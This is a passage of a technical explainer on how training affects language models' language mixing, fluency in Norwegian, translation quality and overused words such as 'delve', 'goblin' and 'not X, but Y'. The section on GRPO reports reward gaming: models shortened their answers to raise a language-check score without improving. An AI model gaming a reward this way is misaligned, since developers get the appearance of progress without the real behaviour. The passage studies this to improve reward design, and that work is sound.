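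The two later studies use similar names for different quantities. In *Controlling Language Confusion in Multilingual LLMs*, Lee, Woo and colleagues (2025) calculate the share of words that are Korean and the share of sentences that are at least 90% Korean. Choo and colleagues' main measure is the response pass rate, the share of answers with no words in a wrong language. They report it twice, once ignoring English words and once counting them as faults.

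Suppose a model writes four Korean answers, each with five ten-word sentences on separate lines. The first is entirely in Korean, the second has one English word, the third has two English words in the same sentence, and the fourth has one whole sentence in English. If the detection program still recognises the sentences with one or two English words as Korean, the measures give the following results.

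| Measure | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marchisio and colleagues: line pass rate | 3 of 4 answers | 75% |
| Marchisio and colleagues: word pass rate | 1 of the 3 answers that passed | 33% |
| Lee and colleagues: words | 187 of 200 words | 93.5% |
| Lee and colleagues: sentences | 18 of 20 sentences | 90% |
| Choo and colleagues: responses, English counted as a fault | 1 of 4 answers | 25% |
| Choo and colleagues: responses, English ignored | 4 of 4 answers | 100% |

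### Cleaner lines, more stray words

Assistant training can cause language confusion as well as reduce it. Across six languages, including Arabic, Korean and Chinese, the base version of Llama 3 70B had a line pass rate of 94.7%, while the assistant version scored 12.1%. In Korean, the rate fell from 98.8% to zero. Marchisio and colleagues attribute this to training data that was too heavily English. Meta's next release, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 99% when users wrote in the language they wanted, but only 81% on cross-lingual prompts.

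To test this explanation, Marchisio and colleagues trained the base version of Command R, a 35-billion-parameter model from their own company, Cohere. They ran SFT followed by preference training, using either English data alone or a mixture of languages.

| Training | Lines, same language | Lines, cross-lingual | Words, same language | Words, cross-lingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English SFT | 77.8% | 78.3% | 96.2% | 91.7% |
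| English SFT, then preference training | 74.3% | 85.7% | 90.9% | 87.4% |
| Multilingual SFT | 98.3% | 78.2% | 95.5% | 90.0% |
| Multilingual SFT, then preference training | 98.9% | 89.4% | 93.4% | 86.9% |

Multilingual SFT nearly eliminated wrong-language lines when users wrote in the language they wanted the reply in, even though only a tenth of its data was in languages other than English. Preference training then helped with cross-lingual requests, perhaps because the model got better at following instructions such as "Reply in French". But the word pass rate fell in every case.

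Part of that fall may have occurred because preference training changed which answers passed the line test and so reached the word test. For cross-lingual requests in Korean, multilingual preference training raised the line pass rate from 81.1% to 93.0% and lowered the word pass rate from 92.1% to 87.7%. The share of answers that passed both tests, found by multiplying the two rates, rose from 75% to 82%, so users who wanted Korean were better off despite the lower word pass rate.

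This can't explain the whole fall. When users wrote in Russian, every answer passed the line test both before and after multilingual preference training, yet the word pass rate dropped from 99.0% to 91.8%.

Marchisio and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that preference training may have made familiar words less likely, and so rarer words more likely. DPO can lower the probability even of words in chosen answers. But this hypothesis doesn't fit the evidence well, because the stray words in this test are English, and training on English pairs should have made many English words familiar. A simpler explanation may be that the preference data was for general quality. If both answers in a pair were in the right language, training on that pair wouldn't have taught the model to avoid stray words.

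They also found that Command R tends to slip into English when several next words are plausible. Its answers to 15 Chinese prompts switched to English in nine places, where the sampling procedure was choosing among 3.6 possible tokens on average, compared with 1.6 elsewhere.

This is why the sampling temperature matters. A program divides every logit by the temperature before turning the logits into probabilities, so a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more probable. If a model is choosing between a Korean word with a probability of 99.5% and an English one with 0.5% at a temperature of 1, the English word's probability rises to about 1.2% at a temperature of 1.2 and falls to 0.05% at 0.7. Command R's word pass rate was 97.2% at a temperature of zero, where the model always picks the most likely token, and 86.5% at a temperature of 1. A developer can therefore remove some language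 confusion without training by lowering the temperature, but the answers will be less varied.

### Korean answers over English ones

Lee and colleagues designed their preference pairs to teach a model which language to use. They suspected that language confusion persists because the usual training raises the probability of the right words but never explicitly penalises the wrong ones. They first measured the loss of two small model families, SmolLM2 and OLMo2, at points throughout pretraining. The loss on Korean text mixed with other languages fell steadily, as it did on pure Korean, so pretraining wasn't teaching the models to reject the mixture.

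For each of about 10,000 Korean prompts, they then paired a chosen answer in Korean with a rejected one in English. In one pair, both answers give the same packing tips for a trip. They trained the models with ORPO, which is ordinary SFT plus a penalty on the rejected answer, and compared this with SFT on the Korean answers alone and with DPO on the pairs. Each model answered 1,000 prompts three times. The table shows the average sentence score for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo2 model.

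| Temperature | No further training | SFT | DPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 1.0 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 1.2 | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.99 |

The rise from 0.30 to 0.99 compares ORPO with no further training. SFT does equally well, and in the hardest setting it is slightly ahead (0.9915 to 0.9881). This counts against the idea that models need an explicit penalty, since SFT on Korean answers has none. ORPO's penalty did make OLMo2 assign a much lower probability to mixed-language text than to pure Korean, with a wider gap than either other method produced. But SFT already left so little confusion that the wider gap couldn't improve the answers much.

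DPO did much worse at the highest temperature, and Lee and colleagues don't analyse why. The reason may lie in the preference pairs. When one answer is wholly Korean and the other wholly English, DPO compares the two languages after the same text only at the first word. After that, it lowers the probability of English words that follow other English words. This gives little direct guidance about an English word in the middle of a Korean sentence, which is where a high temperature causes trouble. SFT, and the SFT term in ORPO, favour the right Korean word at every position, including mid-sentence.

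They also built pairs in which the rejected answer was Korean with English or Chinese words inserted at random. The comparison above doesn't use these pairs. DPO might have done better with them, because more of the training signal would have applied to words in the middle of a Korean answer.

### Correcting the first wrong token

Preference training on whole answers also pushes down the good words in a rejected reply. Choo and colleagues avoid this with Token-Level Policy Optimization (TLPO), which changes the model's probabilities only where it goes wrong:

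1. The model answers a prompt, and a program looks for the first token in a wrong language. If there isn't one, training skips the answer.
2. The program goes back to that position and lists the 16 tokens the model considered most likely there.
3. For each candidate, the model writes three more tokens. This is necessary because some characters take several tokens to spell, so a single token may not show which language it belongs to.
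4. The program marks each candidate as right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

The size of each push depends on how likely the candidate was. If candidate $i$ has probability $p_i$ and reward $R_i$, its push is

$$A_i = \frac{p_i(R_i - \mu)}{Z},$$

where $\mu$ is the average reward weighted by the candidates' probabilities, and $Z$ scales the pushes so that their absolute values add up to 1. Suppose there are just three candidates, two Korean words with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2 and a Ukrainian word with 0.3. A right word earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so $\mu$ is 0.7. Before scaling, the pushes are $0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.15$, $0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.06$ and $0.3 \times (-0.7) = -0.21$. Dividing by their total size, 0.42, gives 0.36, 0.14 and −0.50. The Ukrainian word goes down, both Korean words go up, and the rest of the answer provides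 no training signal at all.

This resembles preference training because it ranks alternatives by which is better, but the alternatives are single tokens and a program ranks them. Wrong-language tokens outside the 16 also became less likely, so the training generalised beyond the tokens the program had marked.

Choo and colleagues tested TLPO on four multilingual models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, training a separate copy of each for Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. They compared it with SFT, DPO and ORPO, and measured general accuracy on ten tests, most of them in English. The last column of the table, calculated from their detailed results, leaves out one of the 16 combinations of model and language.

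| Training | Clean answers, English ignored | Clean answers, English a fault | General accuracy, English ignored | Points of accuracy lost, leaving out Qwen3-8B in Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.68% | 63.27% | 58.35% | |
| SFT | 99.14% | 47.20% | 50.71% | 6.8 |
| DPO | 98.31% | 72.73% | 55.94% | 0.4 |
| ORPO | 97.27% | 69.75% | 55.12% | 1.4 |
| TLPO | 99.19% | 77.59% | 58.08% | 0.3 |

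When English was ignored, SFT removed confusion almost as well as TLPO but did the most damage to other abilities. Gemma 3 4B's accuracy on school mathematics problems in English, for example, fell from 77% to 25%.

Training Qwen3-8B on Japanese pairs with DPO cut its average accuracy from 67.8% to 34.4%, which accounts for most of DPO's average loss. In the other 15 combinations of model and language, DPO lowered accuracy barely more than TLPO did. ORPO failed on the same combination but also lost more accuracy elsewhere. These results don't show that DPO routinely makes a model less capable, but the failure still matters to developers, because they couldn't know in advance which model and language would go wrong, and TLPO had no failure like it.

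DPO removes less confusion than TLPO, and the gap also varies by model. DPO came within 0.3 points of TLPO on Llama and Ministral. Most of the average gap comes from Gemma, where 96.2% of answers were free of confusion after DPO and 98.6% after TLPO.

### Why the results differ

Differences in the preference pairs probably explain most of the disagreement between the studies. Marchisio and colleagues used preference data for general quality. Lee and colleagues paired Korean answers with English ones. For DPO and ORPO, Choo and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each prompt from the model they were training, then paired a preferred answer without language confusion with a rejected answer that had it.

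ORPO beat DPO in Lee and colleagues' study but did worse than DPO in Choo and colleagues'. ORPO behaves much like SFT on the chosen answers, because developers usually give its penalty a small weight. Lee and colleagues took their chosen answers from a dataset and trained two models developed mainly for English, which had a lot to learn from good Korean text. Choo and colleagues took theirs from the model itself. Copying these answers teaches a multilingual model little, because it already gives clean answers about 97% of the time. ORPO therefore has a weak effect on the rare remaining slips, whereas DPO trains strongly against them.

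How well SFT works depends on how much the demonstrations mix languages. Lee and colleagues kept only answers written entirely in Korean, and SFT worked very well. Choo and colleagues removed prompts that contained other languages but don't report filtering the answers in the same way. When they counted English as a fault, 47% of answers were clean after SFT, compared with 63% without training, presumably because the demonstrations contained English terms and the models learned to use them.

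Ignoring English is often the more sensible choice. A Korean engineer may write "GPU" or "API" in the middle of a Korean sentence, and a model that avoids these terms sounds stranger than one that uses them. Suppressing all English also reduced accuracy. Even with TLPO, the average fell by about 2 points instead of 0.3. Choo and colleagues attribute this to how much of the models' knowledge and reasoning is tied to English. Their strict setting may still suit a developer whose users don't read the Latin alphabet.

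The accuracy results also differ. Lee and colleagues found no significant loss from SFT or ORPO, but they tested only multiple-choice questions about Korean knowledge and vocabulary. They left out harder reasoning tests because their models were small. In Choo and colleagues' experiments, SFT reduced accuracy most on mathematics, a loss the Korean test would have missed.

Neither study ran SFT on the model's own clean answers. Choo and colleagues used a dataset's answers for SFT and the model's own for DPO, so the greater harm from SFT could come from imitating somebody else's answers instead of from the loss function. Training a model on its own clean answers should not change how it does mathematics, but it might also remove fewer slips, for the same reason that ORPO did. Testing this would be inexpensive and would show whether developers need comparisons for this problem or only better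 demonstrations.

### When the reward is a language check

A program can find most wrong-language words, so a developer can also skip the preference pairs and use the program's result as a reward. Choo and colleagues tried this with GRPO, which makes a model's higher-scoring answers more likely. An answer scored 1 if it had no language confusion and -1 if it had any.

During GRPO training, Llama's and Ministral's answers became much shorter almost immediately, and Gemma's shrank to about three quarters of their original length. Answers from the fourth model, Qwen, kept their length. Choo and colleagues left GRPO out of their main comparison because they considered the training too unstable.

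This reward favours short answers because each extra word is another chance to use the wrong language. Suppose a model writes a wrong-language word once every 500 words on average. A 100-word answer has an 82% chance of containing no such words, so its average reward is 0.64. For a 400-word answer, the chance is 45% and the average reward is −0.10. The model can therefore raise its score by writing shorter answers, without getting better at keeping to one language.

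Scoring the share of words in the right language would remove this incentive, since both answers would average 99.8%. But a single slip in 400 words would lower the score by only a quarter of a percentage point, so training would do little to discourage it. Adding a reward model that penalises incomplete answers might work better, as it did for word counts and other written constraints. TLPO also uses a language check, but its reward compares tokens at one position, so stopping early doesn't raise the score in the same way.

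### Fluent Norwegian from a judge that lacks it

Checking that a response is in Korean doesn't show whether the Korean is fluent. "I have thirty years" would pass a check for English, but an English speaker would say "I am thirty". Phrasing that shows the influence of another language is called translationese. It is a particular risk in languages in which few instructions and answers have been written, because developers often translate English demonstrations instead.

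In *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) tried to train a Norwegian assistant without translated answers. Norwegian has about 5 million speakers and no handwritten instruction dataset, but researchers have pretrained models on Norwegian text. Samuel and colleagues started with one of these, NorMistral 11B, and ran one pass of SFT on 1,000 English examples so that it would answer requests. They then used reinforcement learning on translated prompts. For each prompt, the model wrote eight answers in Norwegian, and a judge scored them after reading a good English answer to the same request.

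The judge, Mistral Nemo 12B, writes poor Norwegian. It scored answers on correctness, safety, conciseness and other general qualities, and was not told to reward fluency. Samuel and colleagues reasoned that the model being trained had learned fluent Norwegian in pretraining and would keep it as long as it learned only from its own answers.

For comparison, they ran SFT on a copy of the same model using answers translated by a 72-billion-parameter translation model. Five native speakers then read 300 pairs of answers and chose the more fluent one in each, or called the two equal. This took each reader 15 to 20 hours.

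| | Beat translated SFT | Beat Mistral Nemo |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 67.5% | 91.8% |
| Translated SFT | | 87.5% |

A tie counts as half a win, and about a third of the comparisons between the two Norwegian models were ties, so the model trained with reinforcement learning won about half of all the comparisons outright and lost about one in six. Both models were fluent and wrote far better Norwegian than the judge. Most of the difference between them came from occasional traces of translationese in the SFT model's output.

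To compare more judges, Samuel and colleagues trained a scorer that agreed with the native speakers' clear preferences 85.5% of the time. They repeated the reinforcement learning with eight judges, whose own Norwegian scored from 39 to 84 out of 100 for fluency. The resulting models all scored between 92 and 94, and their fluency had almost no correlation with the judge's (0.07). This is good evidence that a model can judge fluency well without writing fluently itself. However, all eight judges answered at least 86% of questions correctly on a Norwegian reading test, so the result may not apply to judges that barely understand the language.

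Even small amounts of translated text reduced fluency. When Samuel and colleagues translated the 1,000 opening examples from English into Norwegian, the final fluency score fell from 94.2 to 91.0, even after reinforcement learning. English examples were safer because they contained no bad Norwegian to copy. They made the model more likely to answer in English at first, but it learned to keep to Norwegian within about 50 training steps.

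Better translation reduced the problem but didn't remove it. SFT on answers translated by the 72-billion-parameter model gave a fluency score of 85.7, compared with 68.2 for answers translated by a small conventional model.

Samuel and colleagues conclude that training on the model's own answers is crucial. Their results support this but don't show that reinforcement learning is necessary, because they didn't test SFT on the best of the model's eight answers, which would also avoid translated text. Their method depends on a pretrained model that already writes the language well, so it can help with languages that lack written demonstrations, but not with those that have too little text for pretraining.

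### When the reference translation isn't the best one

For translation, developers usually have plenty of demonstrations, because people have translated so many texts. In *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) asked whether those human translations are good enough to imitate. They took 2,009 sentences for each language pair from FLORES-200, a respected collection of parallel sentences. GPT-4 and ALMA, an open 13-billion-parameter translation model, translated them between English and German, Czech, Icelandic, Chinese or Russian. Two large scoring models then rated each translation against the source sentence, without a reference translation for comparison.

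| | Average score, into English | Beat the reference | Average score, from English | Beat the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 85.3 | | 87.9 | |
| ALMA | 88.3 | 73% | 85.6 | 42% |
| GPT-4 | 89.2 | 79% | 87.3 | 49% |

These figures come from one scorer, KIWI-XXL. The other, XCOMET, scored the models' translations higher than the reference less often: 54% to 60% of the time into English and 35% to 38% of the time from English.

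In one Chinese-to-English example, the reference reads "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years". GPT-4's version identifies the CEP as Haiti's Provisional Electoral Council, as the Chinese sentence does. Xu and colleagues call the reference flawed because it leaves this out. But FLORES began as English sentences that professionals translated into other languages, so the English reference is the original and the Chinese translator probably added the explanation. This may be why the references look so weak in translation into English. In translation from English, where the references are human translations, they scored slightly higher on average than both models. But a model's version was still often better, so a developer who trains only on references misses many better translations.

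Xu and colleagues made a preference pair from the three versions of each sentence. They averaged the two scorers' scores for each version, used the highest-scoring version as the chosen translation and the lowest as the rejected one, and discarded the third. A human translation could therefore be chosen or rejected. By design, many rejected translations were good apart from a missing detail. SFT on the best version would show the model what to write, but Xu and colleagues argue that it wouldn't teach the model to avoid translations that are nearly right.

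Their loss, CPO, compares the two translations without DPO's frozen reference model and adds an SFT term on the chosen one:

$$L_{\text{CPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big) - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x).$$

CPO leaves out the reference model, which saves memory and time but also changes which pairs count most. DPO starts with the same weight for every pair, whereas CPO gives more weight to pairs where the model currently assigns a higher probability to the worse translation. A translation that omits a phrase has fewer tokens and therefore often a higher total probability. If the complete version's log probability is 10 lower and $\beta$ is 0.1, CPO gives the pair a weight of $\sigma(1) = 0.73$, compared with an initial weight of 0.5 under DPO. CPO therefore penalizes omissions more strongly, and these are the kind of fault Xu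 and colleagues most wanted to remove.

They trained ALMA on about 20,000 of these pairs and 1,000 that people had labelled, adjusting the equivalent of 0.1% of its parameters. They report that the result matched or beat GPT-4 and the winners of an annual translation competition. But their main comparison averages three scoring models, two of which also labelled the training pairs, so some of the gain could come from learning what those two models score highly. Samuel and colleagues' experience suggests checking with native speakers too, since text from even their best translation model made a fluent Norwegian model slightly less natural.

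## Word choice and verbal habits

A model can write fluently and still overuse a phrase. Soon after ChatGPT's release, readers noticed that it overused certain words, most famously "delve", and later that it overused certain sentence patterns. Preference training probably causes some of these habits, because a slight preference among judges can become a strong tendency in a model. Preference comparisons can also help remove them.

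### Where "delve" came from

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, searched 26.7 million abstracts of mostly biomedical papers for words that had become much more common between 2020 and 2024 for no obvious reason, which ruled out words such as "omicron". "Delves", for example, went from 0.21 uses per million words to 14.38. Juzek and Ward then had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new abstracts from its summaries. Of the 50 words they had collected, 21 were also more common in ChatGPT's abstracts than in the originals.

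The 21 words were far rarer in news, Wikipedia and other scientific abstracts than in ChatGPT's output, so ChatGPT's overuse of them probably didn't come from pretraining. Juzek and Ward found no support for the popular theory that "delve" is common in the English of countries where companies hire labellers, such as Nigeria. They used a collection of texts from different varieties of English, but most varieties had only about a million words, too few to show much about such a rare word.

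They also compared Llama 2 before and after assistant training. ChatGPT's abstracts were slightly harder to predict than human ones for the base model, but considerably easier for the assistant version. This points to something in assistant training as the cause, but that training includes SFT as well as RLHF, and ChatGPT's abstracts differ from human ones in more than the 21 words.

Juzek and Ward (2025) counted words directly in a follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*. They gave the base and assistant versions of Llama 3.2 3B the first halves of 9,853 abstracts and had each version write the rest.

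| Word | Base version, uses per million words | Assistant version, uses per million words |
|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 |

"Radar" is on the list because a few of the abstracts were about radar, and only the assistant version kept to the subject. Most of the other words look like habits. The assistant version used 814 words significantly more often than the base version did, and 813 of those more often than the human authors had.

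Juzek and Ward consider preference training the most plausible cause, because nobody has shown that the other differences between the two versions, including SFT, lead to overuse. That is a weak reason to rule SFT out, since the demonstrations might contain the same words.

### A preference of 52 to 48

If preference training is responsible, labellers should prefer text that contains these words. Juzek and Ward first tested this with 201 people in India, who chose between two versions of an abstract, one of which used at least three of the 21 words. The result was inconclusive. When one version opened with "delve", people tended to choose the other. For the remaining abstracts, they very slightly favoured the version with the listed words, but the difference could easily have been chance. The researchers had also forced ChatGPT to include particular words, which makes an abstract read badly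 when a word such as "surpasses" doesn't fit the content.

In their second experiment, Juzek and Ward had Llama write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts without asking for any particular words. They discarded versions with notorious words such as "delve" and scored the rest by how many words they contained that the assistant model uses especially often. They then paired high-scoring with low-scoring versions of about the same length. They recruited 400 people, 90% of them in Africa and the rest in Southeast Asia, and kept 4,039 ratings after removing careless ones. People chose the higher-scoring version 52.4% of the time.

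The researchers call this highly significant, but their test treats the ratings as independent even though each person gave up to 20 ratings and everyone judged pairs from the same set of 30. They also fitted a model that allows for this, but the result they report from it only shows that the share differs from zero. The standard error from that model works out at about 1.6 percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from 49% to 55%, a range that includes an even split.

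If the preference is real, training could amplify it. Under the formula used to show how a mild preference for bold type can become a fixed habit, a 52.4% preference multiplies the odds of the wordier version by 2.6 when $\beta$ is 0.1 and by about 120 when $\beta$ is 0.02. "Nuanced" became more than 80 times as common after assistant training, so a slight preference could be enough to produce that increase under some settings. However, people chose the high-scoring version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced". The experiment therefore doesn't explain the word with the largest increase, unless people had already learned to associate it with AI.

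It also doesn't show why people might like these words. Juzek and Ward recruited in the Global South because companies often hire labellers there, but companies rarely disclose who their labellers are. Labellers tend to be young, and most of the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, so the models may have learned a younger generation's preferences. Regional English may still contribute. Or anyone comparing unfamiliar abstracts quickly may take a word like "intricate" as a sign of quality. In that case, hiring different labellers wouldn't help much, but giving them more time might.

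The habit also appears in other languages. In *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026), Juzek compared model and human continuations of 100,000 texts in each language. According to *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026), GPT-4.1 overused a verb meaning "emphasize" in 24 of the 34 languages. English-speaking labellers could still be the source, because a model could carry a preference learned in English into other languages.

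### How goblins got into ChatGPT

Researchers had to guess from outside at the cause of "delve", but OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a verbal habit through the company's own training records. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for those words to be included in the check. Since the launch, "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more common, mostly in metaphors.

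The numbers didn't seem alarming at the time, but they rose further with GPT-5.4. OpenAI then found that mentions of the creatures were concentrated in answers to users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy answers were 2.5% of all ChatGPT answers but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. The average Nerdy answer therefore had about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as the average answer without that personality.

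OpenAI describes a loop with five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style. OpenAI had designed one of its rewards to encourage the Nerdy personality.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word. OpenAI compared answers to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin", and the Nerdy reward tended to score the creature versions higher in 76.2% of the datasets it audited.
3. Reinforcement learning makes such answers more likely, so the word appears more often in the model's new answers.
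4. Developers reuse some of those answers as demonstrations for SFT. OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in the SFT data for GPT-5.5.
5. SFT makes the word more likely again, so the next batch of answers contains even more of it.

The "goblin" habit began with a reward for a style that OpenAI had described in words. The company mentions no human votes on the word itself, whereas "delve" is usually attributed to the labellers' own taste. A developer can write a sensible description of a playful character and still reward a word that is not in the description.

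The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion without it. The habit therefore seems to have spread during reinforcement learning itself, and reusing the answers could then have spread it further. OpenAI doesn't report retraining a model without the Nerdy reward or without the reused answers, so how much each contributed is unknown.

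To break the loop, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured mentions of creatures (step 1) and filtered training data that contained creature words (step 4). It also retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. The filtering needed some care because the data also mentioned raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons too often, while most mentions of frogs were appropriate.

GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to avoid them to the prompt for Codex, its coding tool.

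### "Not X, but Y"

Mentioning goblins is out of place in most answers, but some overused patterns are often useful. For example, "The bottleneck is not the CPU, but the disk" helps someone who has just upgraded their CPU and seen no improvement. If nobody has mentioned the CPU, the first half of the sentence is unnecessary because it rules out something nobody suggested.

Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Not X, but When*, studied the Mandarin version of this construction. Five commercial models used it 2.5 to 9.2 times as often as the human texts did, after adjusting for text length. They had Claude Sonnet 5.5 classify 307 of the models' uses and then audited its labels. Only 1.3% of these uses were wrong or misleading, but 52.8% were unnecessary, compared with 33.3% in human writing. The human figure comes from just 33 examples.

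They tested whether training might favour the construction by rewriting each "not X, but Y" as "Y, not X" and scoring both versions with five reward models. Where the correction was unnecessary, three of the reward models scored the original higher in 68% to 77% of comparisons, excluding ties. A fourth favoured it less strongly, and the fifth favoured the rewritten version. Two language models acting as judges also favoured the original, by about the same margin whether or not the context called for a correction. In one answer about Lionel Messi's World Cup title, a judge called the sentence "slightly odd logically" but preferred it because it "reads smoothly and passionately".

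Human and AI preferences in public datasets tend to favour the construction. Chosen answers contained it 14.7% more often than rejected ones in the Tülu 3 data and 26.5% more often in the OLMo 2 data. Its use also rose after SFT in all five open model families that Peng and colleagues checked, and rose again after DPO in the two families with a DPO version. SFT may therefore be a source of verbal habits too. But ten of the twelve open models used the construction less than people do, so these increases mostly started from a very low rate and stayed small. As Peng and colleagues note, the comparison is observational, and only controlled retraining could show which stage or data is responsible.

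Boggia (2026), in *Artificial Epanorthosis*, blames preference training for the same habit in English and Italian. "Epanorthosis" is the classical name for correcting oneself for effect, as in "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation". He argues that labellers like answers that sound confident, and that this device sounds especially confident. This is a reasonable guess, but he infers it from Juzek and Ward's work on single words and didn't compare models before and after preference training.

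His measurements only partly support the usual complaint. In English speeches, three Claude models used the figure 33.5 times per 10,000 words, compared with 14.9 in human speeches. In informal answers to questions, they used it 1.3 times, compared with 8.2 for people. The other genres showed no clear difference. The samples were small, and neither difference would be statistically significant after correcting for the number of genres tested. The human speeches were mostly from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. A larger study, cited in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), compared web articles on matched topics and counted a wider range of phrases, including "rather than" and "not just". GPT-6 Astra used them at about 12 times the human rate.

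### Why familiar text wins

An overused phrase is one sign of a wider loss of variety. In their 2025 paper introducing a method called Verbalized Sampling, Zhang and colleagues offered typicality bias as an explanation. They found that people tend to prefer the answer to which a base model assigns a higher probability, even when both answers are equally correct. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that even a perfect reward model would preserve this bias, because it is in the preferences.

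The earlier formula for RLHF's best model shows what such a bias would do. Suppose the learned reward is an answer's real quality $q$ plus a bonus for familiarity, $\alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best model then becomes

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{1 + \alpha/\beta}\, e^{q(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose a model starting a fantasy story names the heroine Elara with a probability of 0.5, Nadia with 0.3 and Freya with 0.2, and all three names are equally good. With $\alpha = 0.5$, labellers would choose Elara over Nadia only 56% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is 6, so training raises Elara's probability to 0.95 and lowers Nadia's to 0.04 and Freya's to less than 0.01.

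In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that the penalty for moving away from the reference model leads a model to give majority opinions too much weight, which produces repetitive wording and structure. The two explanations are compatible, because the loss of variety in the formula depends on the ratio between $\alpha$, which describes the labellers, and $\beta$, which describes the penalty. Slocum and colleagues split the penalty into a part that rewards variety and a part that keeps the model close to the reference, so developers can adjust each separately. They report more varied wording and content as a result.

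Demonstrations can also narrow variety, but they don't always. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that SFT could raise or lower a model's variety to bring it closer to that of the target data. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) cites earlier research in which SFT reduced variety less than RLHF did.

Verbalized Sampling changes the request and leaves the model as it is. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking for five jokes about coffee with the probability of each, then picking one at random according to those probabilities. A request for one joke tends to produce the model's most likely joke, whereas a list has room for others. Asking for the probabilities may add little, though. In tests on simple questions in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), GPT-4o covered 89.8% of the possible answers when asked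 for 50, and 84.3% when asked to include probabilities. Llama 8B covered 88.6% and 89.8%, respectively.

### Training against the first token of a phrase

The simplest way to stop a model from using a phrase is to block it during generation. But software that blocks single tokens can't block only the word "catatonic" if the model writes it as "cat" followed by "atonic", because blocking "cat" also blocks every other word that starts with that token.

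Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, built a sampler that detects an unwanted phrase once it is complete, returns to where the phrase began, lowers the probability of its first token and samples again. At a moderate setting, the phrase can remain if there is no good alternative. Suppose a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, and the next word is "tapestry" with a probability of 0.99 or "mural" with a probability of 0.0005. Dividing the first probability by 100 gives 0.0099, still about 20 times the second, so the model writes "tapestry".

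The sampler removed every listed phrase without lowering the quality of the writing, but its backtracking cut the number of tokens generated per second by 69% with 1,000 banned phrases and by 96% with 8,000. Paech and colleagues therefore used the sampler to produce training data for Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), which teaches the model to avoid the phrases by itself.

Each training example stops just before a banned phrase would begin. In one, the text so far is "Once upon a time, Princess", the rejected token is "Elara", and the chosen tokens are "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde". "Elara" is rejected because Gemma 3 12B used the name about 85,000 times as often as people do. The rest of the answer gives no training signal, as in the token-level training against language mixing.

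For each chosen token $c$, let $\Delta_c$ be its logit minus the rejected token's logit. FTPO reduces a weighted average of

$$\log\left(1 + e^{m - \Delta_c}\right), \qquad \text{with weights } w_c = \min\left(1, \max\left(0, \frac{m - \Delta_c}{m}\right)\right).$$

The margin $m$ is 2 by default. If Nadia's logit is below Elara's, that comparison has full weight. If it is 1 above, the weight is 0.5, and once it is 2 above, the weight is zero and training on that comparison stops. DPO has no such stopping point, so it keeps widening the gap. FTPO also penalises changes to the logits of all other tokens, and large changes to the logits of the chosen and rejected tokens.

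Paech and colleagues compared FTPO with DPO on the same data, except that DPO used only one chosen token per example. The table shows the results for Gemma 3 12B. Language models scored the writing, and vocabulary variety is given relative to the original model.

| Training | Phrases removed | Writing quality | Quality of long stories | Variety of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 |
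| FTPO, 2,000 phrases | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 |
| DPO, 2,000 phrases | 82% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 |
| FTPO, 8,000 phrases | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 |
| DPO, 8,000 phrases | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 |

Blocking tokens was much worse than either, with a writing score of 28 for 8,000 phrases. The output became repetitive and incoherent.

Some of DPO's damage came from running it with a $\beta$ of 0.1. In a separate test with 1,000 phrases, raising $\beta$ to 1 almost eliminated the loss of quality, but DPO then removed only 75% of the phrases, compared with 94% for FTPO. FTPO still has the advantage, though a smaller one than the table suggests. FTPO also worked less well on Llama 3.3 70B, which was so prone to repeating itself after training that the researchers adjusted only its final layer, removing 66% of the phrases.

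### When plain examples work better

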